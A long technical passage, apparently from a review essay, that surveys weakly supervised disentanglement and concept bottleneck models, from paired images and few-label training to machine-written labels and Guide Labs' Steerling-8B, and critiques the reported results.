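In an example pair, a shape has moved sideways and nothing else has changed. A partly trained encoder has three features that so far roughly follow size, colour and position, and each Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.2. Because the standard deviations are equal, δ is the squared difference between the means divided by 0.08 (2 × 0.2²).

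| Feature | Means of the two images | δ | Means after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly size) | 0.90, 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| 2 (mostly colour) | −0.40, −0.30 | 0.1 | −0.35, −0.35 |
| 3 (mostly position) | 1.20, −0.60 | 40.5 | 1.20, −0.60 |

The threshold is about 20.3, so the first two features count as shared. The first had encoded some information about position, since it fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when the shape moved. Averaging its two values erases that information, so the decoder reconstructs both images slightly wrong. Training can reduce this error by moving all the information about position into the third feature.

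Locatello and colleagues write that this rule always finds the correct number of changes once the encoder is disentangled. This holds when one factor changes, but the rule can fail when two factors change by different amounts. If the colour had also changed a little, with a δ of 10, the rule would wrongly average it because 10 is below 20.3.

The researchers compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 unsupervised ones, on five data sets that included photographs of a robot arm. Models that used the adaptive rule consistently had more disentangled features than the unsupervised models, and they worked best when few factors changed. Low reconstruction error on the pairs identified the best runs well enough that choosing a model needed no labels either. Classifiers trained only on objects that shared one property, such as being red, lost some accuracy on objects without it but remained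 well above chance.

However, all the pairs in these experiments were artificial. The researchers made each pair by taking the known factors of an image, giving some of them new random values, and looking up the matching image. Changes in real video are less controlled, and Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

### Whoever chooses the pairs chooses the factors

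A model trained on such pairs can separate position from colour without any indication of which feature is which. A person still has to name each feature by varying it and watching how the image changes. If the features are well separated, this takes only about one demonstration per concept.

The choice of pairs also determines which description of color explains the changes most sparsely, which images alone can't do. One viewer describes the orange teapot from earlier by its hue, and another by its red, green and blue intensities. If someone makes pairs by changing only the hue, with saturation and brightness fixed, the sparse explanation is in terms of hue. If they change only the red intensity, it is in terms of red, green and blue. The individual images can be identical in both collections, so the extra information comes from the person's choice of what to hold fixed.

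When pairs of images come from video, the footage determines which features they share, and the result is not always useful. Any two frames of the same crow share both wing colour and tail colour, so such pairs cannot separate the two, however long the film is. They are much better suited to separating the bird's pose from the lighting. To separate wing colour from tail colour, someone would have to find pairs of birds with matching wings and different tails.

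### Reading a feature and changing it

Finding matching birds on purpose takes more work than taking frames from a video, but it supplies more information because the person knows what the birds have in common. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) had already used pairs labelled with the attribute that changed but not the size of the change. It says there is in general no guarantee of separating all the factors.

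Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out which guarantees each kind of signal gives. They divide disentanglement into two properties. Take a model that draws objects from a list of features, one of which is supposed to stand for size:

- The feature is consistent if the object's size stays the same whenever the feature does, whatever happens to the other features.
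- The feature is restricted if changing it alone changes nothing but the object's size.

A feature can have either property without the other. In the table, z₁ is the supposed size feature and z₂ is the supposed colour feature.

| Size of the object | Colour of the object | Is z₁ consistent? | Is z₁ restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | z₁ + z₂ | Yes | No |
| z₁ + z₂ | z₂ | No | Yes |
| z₁ | z₂ | Yes | Yes |

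The difference matters to anyone who uses a concept bottleneck model. In the first row, a user can read the size from z₁ alone, but if she corrects a wrong size without changing z₂, the colour that the code describes changes too. In the second row, she can adjust the size without side effects, but she can't read it from z₁. Disentanglement requires both properties.

Shu and colleagues proved the following guarantees, for a model that exactly reproduces the distribution of the data together with the extra signal:

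| Signal | What a person supplies | What it guarantees for the size feature |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted labelling | The size of the object in each image | Consistency |
| Match pairing, size shared | Pairs with the same size, other factors free to differ | Consistency |
| Match pairing, size changed | Pairs that differ only in size | Restrictiveness |
| Rank pairing | Which of two objects is larger | Consistency |

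In this theory, labeling every image with an object's size guarantees no more disentanglement than comparing the sizes of two objects at a time, and comparisons are often easier to make. People can tell which of two objects is bigger without a ruler. They can also collect matching pairs, such as photographs of different people in the same glasses, without defining the style of the glasses. Rank pairing requires the feature to put objects in the same order as their true sizes. Alignment needs this monotonic relationship in addition to disentanglement, and matching pairs don't provide it.

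If two features are each consistent, they are also consistent as a group, and if a group of features is consistent, the remaining features are restricted. Suppose a designer has one set of image pairs for each of size, colour and position, and the images in each pair share that set's factor. The colour and position features are then consistent as a group, so the size feature is restricted. The size pairs also make it consistent, so it is disentangled. The same argument works for colour and position. The designer can also name each feature, because they know which set of pairs it belongs to. This takes one label per set of pairs instead of one per image.

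Experiments on five data sets supported the theory. Generators trained on pairs for every factor reliably reached high MIG scores. When Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on 3DShapes to have one property for one factor, the models generally had that property but also tended to have the other one, which the theory doesn't guarantee. The researchers attribute this to the inductive biases of the networks but can't explain it. They suspect that this effect misled earlier researchers, who labelled only some of the factors and believed that the labels alone had disentangled them.

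### Time, class and other side information

Some data sets already contain a useful signal, such as the time a camera records or the class label that comes with many photographs. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) proposed a general way to use such side information, by training a network to tell real combinations of data and side information from shuffled ones. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to VAEs and called the result the identifiable VAE, or iVAE.

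An ordinary VAE compares every code with the same standard Gaussian. An iVAE learns a separate distribution of codes for each value u of the side information, and assumes that the factors are independent once u is known:

p(z | u) = p(z₁ | u) × p(z₂ | u) × … × p(zₙ | u)

This is weaker than requiring independence across the whole data set. For example, wing and tail colour can be correlated across bird species, as long as they vary independently within each species.

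The side information must also affect the factors in enough different ways. If there are n factors and u controls m parameters of each one's distribution, the theorem needs at least nm + 1 values of u, and their effects on the parameters must be linearly independent. Five factors whose means and variances both change would therefore require at least 11 classes or time periods. Under some further smoothness conditions, the learned features then match the factors, except that their order may differ and each may be transformed separately.

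Khemakhem and colleagues found an important exception. The rotation problem returns if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change from class to class. When the variances are equal, each class is a round cloud of points in a different place, and rotating all the clouds together describes the data equally well. Variances that differ between classes solve the problem. For example, if size varies more than position in one class and less in another, the clouds become ellipses stretched in different directions, and their axes show which coordinates are right.

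To test the method, the researchers generated five sources whose distributions changed over 40 periods of 1,000 samples each, and mixed them with a neural network. The iVAE's features had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover them. In the published paper, the researchers also claimed a proof for discrete data, but they later found an error and withdrew that claim.

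These sources were short lists of numbers, and the side information was certain to affect all of them. With photographs, a designer has to check which factors the side information affects. The time of day changes the light on a bird but not the shape of its beak, and the theorem can't identify a factor whose distribution doesn't change with u. The choice of side information, like the choice of pairs, therefore determines which factors the model can find.

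### A hundred labelled images

If no convenient pairs or side information exist, a designer can label every factor in a few images. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained more than 52,000 models on four data sets to test how much 100 or 1,000 labelled images would help. A hundred images are 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of the smallest data set. Because dSprites has five factors, labelling 100 of its images requires 500 values.

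The researchers used the labels in two ways. First, they trained many VAEs without labels and kept the one that scored best on the labelled images. MIG and DCI disentanglement scores computed from 100 labelled images agreed well with those computed from 10,000 test images, so 100 labelled images are enough to identify the unsupervised runs that happened to disentangle well.

The second way was to train on most of the labels directly. Each factor got its own feature, and a penalty grew as that feature, squashed to lie between 0 and 1, moved further from the labelled value. This worked better than selection alone. With 100 labelled images, a model trained this way had the best score in 70.5% of comparisons across data sets and metrics. An encoder trained only on the labelled images did worse than the models that also learned from unlabelled ones.

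The labels could also be rough:

| Labels on 100 images | Share of comparisons in which training on labels won |
|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| At most five levels per factor | 64.8% |
| Each value has a 10% chance of being random | 67.5% |
| Two factors only | 50.0% |

These percentages compare the two ways of using the labels, not the quality of the features, which coarse or noisy labels reduced only a little. Locatello and colleagues advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely. This makes the work easier for the person labelling, since choosing "small", "medium" or "large" takes less effort than measuring.

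A data set of simple shapes makes any method look better, however, because it contains every combination of its factors and nothing else. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) tested a concept bottleneck model with few labels, on data that included photographs of celebrities. A GlanceNet is a VAE with two groups of features. One group holds the named concepts, and a linear classifier computes the answer from these alone. The other holds whatever else the decoder needs to rebuild the image, so the concepts don't have to account for every detail. Training on labels for some of the images moves the concept features towards the right values.

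Marconato and colleagues labelled between 1% and 100% of the training images and compared GlanceNets with ordinary concept bottleneck models that had the same labels. GlanceNets' features were better aligned in 13 of 15 cases, and their accuracy was about the same. On dSprites and on rendered images of shapes held by a robot arm, both kinds of model were already highly aligned at 1%. But 1% of those sets is still roughly 5,900 and 11,000 images, respectively. On the faces, 1% was at most 1,300 images, and both kinds of model struggled. The faces should have been a lenient test, since the researchers had kept only the ten of 40 attributes that the ordinary model could learn well.

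GlanceNets also aim to prevent leakage, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Marconato and colleagues repeated the earlier leakage test on odd and even digits, with "4" and "5" as the only concepts. Leakage, measured as twice the gap between accuracy and chance, was about 28% for the ordinary model and 2% for the GlanceNet. The improvement came from a separate step that detected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits and answered at random for them; without it, the GlanceNet leaked about 30%. Rejecting unfamiliar images is sensible, but the concept features still contained the extra information.

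Marconato and colleagues (2023) name two weaknesses of their design. It needs a moderate but non-trivial number of annotations, and those annotations have to use the vocabulary of the person who will read the explanations.

### Slots with 1% of the labels

The experiments so far treated each image as a single object or scene. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, May 2026) combines a small number of labels with slot attention. Its model, SlotVAE, divides an image into slots, and separate small networks turn each slot into blocks of features for shape, colour, size, material and position. This addresses a weakness of slots learned without labels, which can isolate an object but leave its properties mixed together.

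Tiwari and colleagues used 70,000 rendered CLEVR images, each with up to ten objects. The table lists the accuracy for each concept alongside that of random guessing.

| Labelled images | Size | Material | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (700) | 88% | 84% | 71% | 22% |
| 5% (3,500) | 96% | 90% | 81% | 44% |
| 15% (10,500) | 97% | 94% | 84% | 79% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 93% | 91% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 33% | 13% |

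They conclude that structural properties need fewer labels than surface properties. Colour fits this conclusion, but material, also a surface property, did almost as well as size. The number of possible values may matter as much. CLEVR has two sizes, two materials and three shapes, but eight colours.

The number of labels needed also depends on what the concepts are used for. The researchers passed the predicted concepts to Popper, a program that searches for logical rules. With 1% of the labels, Popper could still learn the rule "contains a yellow sphere". It needed about 25% to learn a rule about a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. It failed to learn "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" with 25% but succeeded with 75%. A rule that combines several concepts fails if any one of them is unreliable.

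On photographs of skin lesions, a built-in division into lesion and background partly made up for scarce labels, but lowered accuracy when labels were plentiful. With 1% of the labels, a model with two slots, enough for the lesion and the surrounding skin, diagnosed 67.7% of the lesions correctly, compared with 49.5% for a model with one slot. With 75% of the labels, the two-slot model diagnosed 76.5% correctly, compared with 90.0% for the one-slot model.

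Tiwari and colleagues emphasise a comparison between the SlotVAE and DINOv2 on a second collection of lesions that neither model had trained on. With 1% of the labels, the SlotVAE correctly classified 74.7% of these lesions as malignant or benign, and DINOv2 69.5%. This is weak evidence that the SlotVAE had learned better concepts. DINOv2 was far ahead on the original collection (81.5% to 65.7%), and with 15% of the labels the SlotVAE's accuracy on the new lesions fell to 64.0%, below DINOv2's. A lead that came from better concepts should not have disappeared with more labels.

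### Which one is the odd one out?

Unlike all the signals above, similarity judgements don't require anyone to have particular factors in mind. A person looks at three pictures and picks the one that fits least well, without having to say why.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) used 4.7 million such judgements from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the paper's publication in *Nature* in November. The paper addresses a weakness in vision models, which group closely related things well but often miss broad categories. One standard transformer represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background.

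The method has three stages:

1. Take a large pretrained model as a teacher, and fit a linear transformation of its features so that their inner products predict people's choices, including how uncertain the choices are.
2. Group the 1.28 million images of ImageNet into clusters according to the transformed features. Draw triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another, and let the teacher judge them.
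3. Fine-tune other vision models until their inner products give similar judgements, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

To test the results, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people. The table shows how often models picked the same odd one out as the majority of people, and how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Triplets | Models before | Models after | One person |
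|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two images of one class, one of another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were in the broad categories, where the tuned models matched the majority better than a typical person did. Fine-tuning also helped with ordinary tasks. When classifiers had one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 tests. On a set of photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

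Collecting these judgements took a lot of human work. They outnumber the 3.7 million annotations in Caltech's bird dataset, although designers can reuse them for any number of models. They also average over people. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that similarity may differ between individuals and cultures, and that their models ignore context. A cook and a botanist might well disagree about whether a tomato belongs with a cucumber or a strawberry.

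A more basic limit is that the method doesn't ensure that individual features are readable. It compares images by the inner products of their features, and rotating all the features together leaves every inner product unchanged. Millions of judgements can therefore move the features of lizard images closer to those of dog images without making any single feature stand for "animal". The gains with one labelled example per class suggest that the judgements make a concept easier to find afterwards, but a person still has to supply that example.

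## Can labels written by other models replace human ones?

Comparing pictures or labelling a hundred of them takes far less work than labelling every concept, but people still have to do it. Another model could do it instead. Models that learned from captioned images already connect pictures with words such as "wing" and "red". Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe the usual recipe for turning this knowledge into a concept bottleneck model (CBM):

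1. Ask a language model which properties would help to identify each class. For a cardinal, it might suggest "red feathers" and "thick beak".
2. Have a vision-language model score every concept on every training image. CLIP does this by comparing the image's vector with the vector of the concept's description. Other models answer yes or no, and Grounding DINO also draws a box around what it found.
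3. Train the first half of the CBM to reproduce these scores.
4. Train a linear layer, usually a sparse one, to compute the answer from the concepts.

Some versions skip step 3 and run CLIP on each new image. Researchers call these models "label-free", although they still train on task labels. Language models sometimes propose concepts that are irrelevant or can't be seen in a picture, and the finished classifier may rely on them anyway.

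### Machine labels against human ones

To test the later steps on their own, Debole and colleagues gave every model the same list of concepts, for which correct labels already existed. They used three data sets:

- 3DShapes, with 42 concepts. The task was to say whether the scene contained a red pill.
- CelebA's celebrity faces, with 39 concepts. The task was to predict the person's recorded gender.
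- CUB's birds, with 112 concepts and 200 species.

The next table compares the machine labels with the existing ones. Precision is the share of the machine's "present" labels that were correct, and recall is the share of present concepts that the machine labeled "present".

| Precision / recall | 3DShapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
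| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labels were worst on the simplest images. Words for colours and shapes must have appeared often in all three models' training data, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the computer-drawn scenes looked too unlike the training images. The high precision on birds calls for some caution, because CUB's usual labels describe species, not individual photographs.

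Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on the machine labels and compared them with an ordinary CBM. In the table, the first number is the F1 score for the task, and the second is the AUC for the concepts, the chance that a feature ranks an image with its concept above one without it.

| Task F1 / concept AUC | 3DShapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with the existing labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
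| CBM with LLaVA's labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo (CLIP scores used directly) | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM (CLIP) | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

The label-free CBM almost matched the ordinary CBM on all three tasks, but its concepts were far less accurate. On faces, every model trained on machine labels did at least as well as the ordinary CBM at the task but had worse concepts. A designer who checked only task accuracy would have missed the problem.

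Many of the AUCs are surprisingly low. Guessing gives 0.5, so a score of 0.25 means that a feature tends to be higher when its concept is absent. Debole and colleagues attribute the low concept scores to poor annotation, but random annotation would give about 0.5, so something else must have lowered them. The scores show that the features don't track the concepts they are named after. But they are a poor guide to which of the low-scoring models is best, because a feature that is consistently wrong contains more information about its concept than one that is random.

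Part of the task accuracy came from leakage. Debole and colleagues measured leakage, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how much better the predicted concepts work for the task than the true ones. The label-free CBM scored 0.64 on 3DShapes and 0.53 on faces, and VLG-CBM scored 0.92 on faces. All the models with machine labels scored 0.02 or less on birds, perhaps because the true concepts identify the species so well that little remains to leak. The image encoder probably explains much of the accuracy on birds, since every model except LaBo started from a network already trained on CUB, and LaBo did much worse at the task.

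Earlier papers on these methods reported higher accuracy on birds, using vocabularies of up to ten thousand machine-written concepts. Debole and colleagues suggest that a long list carries more information about the answer, even if the concepts are meaningless. If so, accuracy would be an even worse guide to the quality of the concepts.

The annotators in these tests were small models even by the standards of April 2025, and much better ones exist now, so the figures don't show how well a current model would label birds or faces. But better labels alone would not close the gap between task accuracy and concept quality, since the ordinary CBM also leaked on all three data sets.

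### Choosing a few concepts and naming them last

The problem of long lists has led some researchers to reverse the recipe. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, start from the unnamed features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), keep only those that a task needs, and name them at the end. An ordinary classifier trained on the same frozen network acts as a teacher:

1. Fit the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's outputs by least squares. Call the unexplained part R.
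2. Take the inputs with the largest unexplained part, and find the regions that the teacher relies on but the chosen concepts don't.
3. Shortlist the SAE features that are most active in those regions.
4. Add the feature j with the highest score, ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ lists the feature's activation on every input.
5. Repeat until the accuracy is close to the teacher's or stops improving.

The final classifier trains with a random number of the later concepts switched off, so it learns to classify using only the first few. It can then stop early on an easy image and use more concepts on a hard one. On six image and two text data sets, the method needed about a tenth as many concepts as other methods without concept labels, and its accuracy stayed close to the teacher's.

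Features can be named better when there are fewer of them. Naming methods usually pick the phrase whose CLIP vector is most similar to the feature. For a few dozen features, an automated agent can instead edit images to test, for example, whether a feature responds to colour or shape. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, which is practical for dozens of concepts but not for thousands.

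The procedure selects the concepts the teacher uses, which may not be the ones a person would use. Suppose a teacher tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The score in step 4 then favours a "snow" feature, because it explains exactly the cases that the other concepts miss. The feature could be accurately named and still be the wrong reason for the answer. Stammer and colleagues point out that such shortcuts are easier to spot in a short list, but the person checking the list still needs to know about wolves.

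### Atlas, a machine-written vocabulary

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June 2026, describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It is the largest attempt to train on machine-written concepts, and it starts with a fixed set of concept names. The results below come from Guide Labs, which describes itself as a "product-focused research company" and has an interest in them because it sells the approach.

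No suitable list of concepts existed for text from the whole web, so the company built a system called Atlas to write one:

1. Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model, read 44 million short passages and tagged each with phrases for its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. An algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. Mistral rated how well each cluster held together, and about 17,000 failed. Mistral named the others, and merging near-duplicates left a library of 33,732 concepts, such as "Mindfulness and relaxation".
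3. A smaller model learned from 2.3 million of the passages to assign these concepts, and then labelled some 11 billion passages, or about 1.5 trillion tokens.

Mistral also scored the results on a scale where 5 means that a concept is central to the passage, 3 that it is moderately present, and 2 that it is only weakly present. The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them 3.50, but the labels Steerling learned from, which the small model produced in step 3, averaged only 2.94. Guide Labs counts any score of 2 or more as a success, which is lenient for training data.

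People rated tags and concepts for 50 passages, and their scores were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's. This is reassuring, but the sample is small, and the report gives only Mistral's scores for the labels from step 3. Mistral tagged the text, filtered the clusters, named the concepts and graded most of the work. If it gets a specialised term wrong, it may well repeat the mistake at every stage.

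### The additive concept layer

For each token, Steerling's transformer produces a vector h. An ordinary language model would compute its word scores from h directly. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Each of the 33,732 known concepts has its own learned vector, and k is the sum of these vectors, weighted by how active each concept is. The part u is the same kind of sum over 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the last step of the model is linear, the score for a word y splits in the same way:

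score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the model's output vector for that word. A user can therefore see exactly how much each concept added to the score.

However, ε is defined as the remainder, so the three parts always add up to exactly h, even if the concepts are random. The concepts can get their meaning only from training.

The known concepts get their meaning from Atlas's labels, which apply to whole passages. The training loss therefore uses the probability that a concept is active at one token or more, 1 − ∏ₜ(1 − aₜ), where aₜ is its activation at token t. If a three-token passage has activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for "finance", the combined probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64, and training moves it towards 1 if Atlas labelled the passage "finance". The discovered concepts learn to reproduce what the known ones leave out, with a penalty for overlapping with them.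 Training switches the residual off at random to discourage the model from relying on it.

During training, the model also sometimes receives Atlas's labels in place of its own concept activations, to limit leakage. In a trial with a smaller model, when the company kept using the labels half the time, the known concepts' vectors came to favour words that matched their names, scoring about 3.7 out of 5 with Mistral as the judge. When it phased the labels out early, the score stalled near 2.6, although the model predicted text just as well. The layer's structure was the same in both cases, so structure alone was not enough to keep the concepts matched to their names.

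### How much runs through named concepts?

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the concept layer as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The residual already makes this an overstatement. To measure its role, the June report uses a score called concept contribution:

(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

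The finished model averages 0.876, so the residual accounts for about 12% of the total. But the score counts known and discovered concepts together, and it ignores whether their contributions cancel. Three invented predictions show why this matters:

| Known | Discovered | Residual | Word's score | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 4 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |

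In the first case, concepts with names from Atlas explain most of the word's score. In the second, they explain a ninth of it. In the third, the known and discovered concepts cancel out, leaving only the residual. The published average is consistent with all three cases, so the share that named concepts explain could be anywhere from almost nothing to 88%. The discovered concepts have more capacity, since the finished model uses up to 128 of them for each token but only 32 known ones.

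It helps if the discovered concepts are readable too. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them afterwards from the words they promote most. The concepts include British spellings, "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters. Most discovered concepts scored around 0.20–0.30 on a coherence measure computed from the model's own vectors, while most known ones scored around 0.35–0.45. A language model rated both groups as similarly crisp and useful, but it was given only the top words and the labels. The names describe features that Steerling-8B had already formed, so they have the same weakness as names for SAE features.

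According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, removing the residual from the trained model has only a small effect on several standard tests. But when the company trained a smaller model without a residual, it performed worse from the start. On a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, where guessing gives 25%, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Both results can be right, since a multiple-choice test may need less detail than writing text does. But the second is better evidence of whether a model could do without unexplained features.

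Even a large total can be hard to interpret. In an example about investing all one's savings in a single stock, the five largest contributions include "Risk and Danger" at 0.017 and "Investing and Capital Markets" at 0.011. If these are shares of the whole, the five concepts together account for about 5% of the output.

The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises a different objection, that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The additive layer partly answers this, because any active concept changes the word scores unless its contribution happens to be zero. But this doesn't guarantee that a user can control the model through its concepts. After the main training run, the company tried to steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its internal state. About a third of the concepts it tested stayed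 inactive however large it made the vector.

A second phase of training therefore included practice in responding to such pushes. Afterwards, steered text scored 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 and 1.59 with the earlier version, so steering made the concept more prominent but the writing clearly worse.

### Scale and cost

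Guide Labs also trained smaller models at several sizes and found that four measures of interpretability improved with computing power. The models recognised Atlas's concepts more accurately, overlapped less between known and discovered concepts, relied less on the residual, and had concept vectors that better matched their names. The company then extrapolated these trends to Steerling, which used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of the small models:

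| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Match between names and promoted words (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Overlap of known and discovered concepts (low is good) | 2.19 | 1.55 |

The predictions are reasonably close, although the fitted curves explain only 50–73% of the variation among the small models. These measures also compare the model with Atlas's labels or Mistral's judgements, so they show that agreement with other models improved with scale. The company also reports that Steerling detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%. If Atlas labelled those test passages too, a model that copied all of Atlas's mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them.

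Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data and concludes that "data buys human alignment". In Steerling's own training, however, the match between names and promoted words peaked near 4 in the first third of the main run and fell to 3.73 by the end. More data didn't prevent the decline, but it may not have caused it either, because the company was changing other settings over the same period.

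The concept layer makes up only about 4% of Steerling's parameters, compared with 89% in the smallest test model. In the small models, it only slightly changed how quickly performance improved with computing power. On seven standard tests, Steerling averaged 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size. It scored higher than Llama 2 (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but well below OLMo 2 (67.3%).

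Those six models used 2–16 times as much computation, which makes the result respectable. They were also trained on different data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the concept layer. All six date from 2023 to early 2025, so the comparison doesn't cover today's best models.

### Do people recognise the concepts?

Guide Labs ran a small study of whether the names in Atlas make sense to people. For each concept, it listed the words that are unusually common in passages with that label, ranked by P(word | concept) / P(word). Nine people saw these lists for 100 concepts, without the names, and wrote their own. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, were borderline in 27%, and were incoherent in 17%.

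Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar vector | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

Machine-written names can be as good as names people write from the same list of words. Atlas had an advantage, though, because Mistral received 50–100 tags for each cluster, while people saw only the words. The 34 concepts also make up only about 0.1% of the library.

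More importantly, the word lists came from passages that Atlas had labelled, not from Steerling's features, so the study tests the vocabulary rather than the model. The evidence linking the names to the features is Mistral's score of 3.77. Nobody in the study used the concepts to predict what Steerling would write or to correct its mistakes, which is what a concept bottleneck is for.

### Are machine labels still supervision?

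Machine labels save a project the expense of new human labelling. Guide Labs didn't need people to read 11 billion passages, and a designer who uses CLIP doesn't have to pay a bird expert. The labels still draw on human judgements, but those were collected earlier for other purposes, and any number of projects can reuse them.

Labels written by other models still depend on human input, so using them doesn't show that inductive biases are enough. An architecture alone can't determine whether a person thinks of the orange teapot in terms of hue or of red, green and blue intensities. A vision-language model can learn this from captions, because people write "orange" and almost never write "high red, medium green, low blue". Its labels therefore add information from people that is absent from the pixels. Guide Labs acknowledges this dependence, introducing Atlas with the words "we need supervision".

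The strongest evidence on the other side is Steerling's discovered concepts, some of which people can name even though the concepts had no labels. But these concepts came from text, which people had already divided into words. A feature for British spelling, for example, is already a pattern in human writing, so it is much weaker evidence that a network could find "wing" in photographs without help.

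A CBM trained on another model's labels also learns that model's mistakes. For example, an annotator that has mostly seen neckties on men might mark "necktie" on any man in a dark suit. A CBM trained on its labels would then learn a feature labelled "necktie" that means something closer to "man in a suit". This feature may help to predict gender, so task accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake, and a test on more labels from the same annotator would count it as correct. Only a comparison with labels from another source can reveal it. 3DShapes made this possible because the program that drew its scenes had recorded their true colours and shapes.

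Photographs come with no such record, so people have to do the check. It also matters most where experts are scarce. If the annotator model was trained on little text about a rare disease, or on few scans of it, its labels carry little human knowledge of that disease. Correcting them takes up the time of doctors, which the designer hoped to save by using the model.
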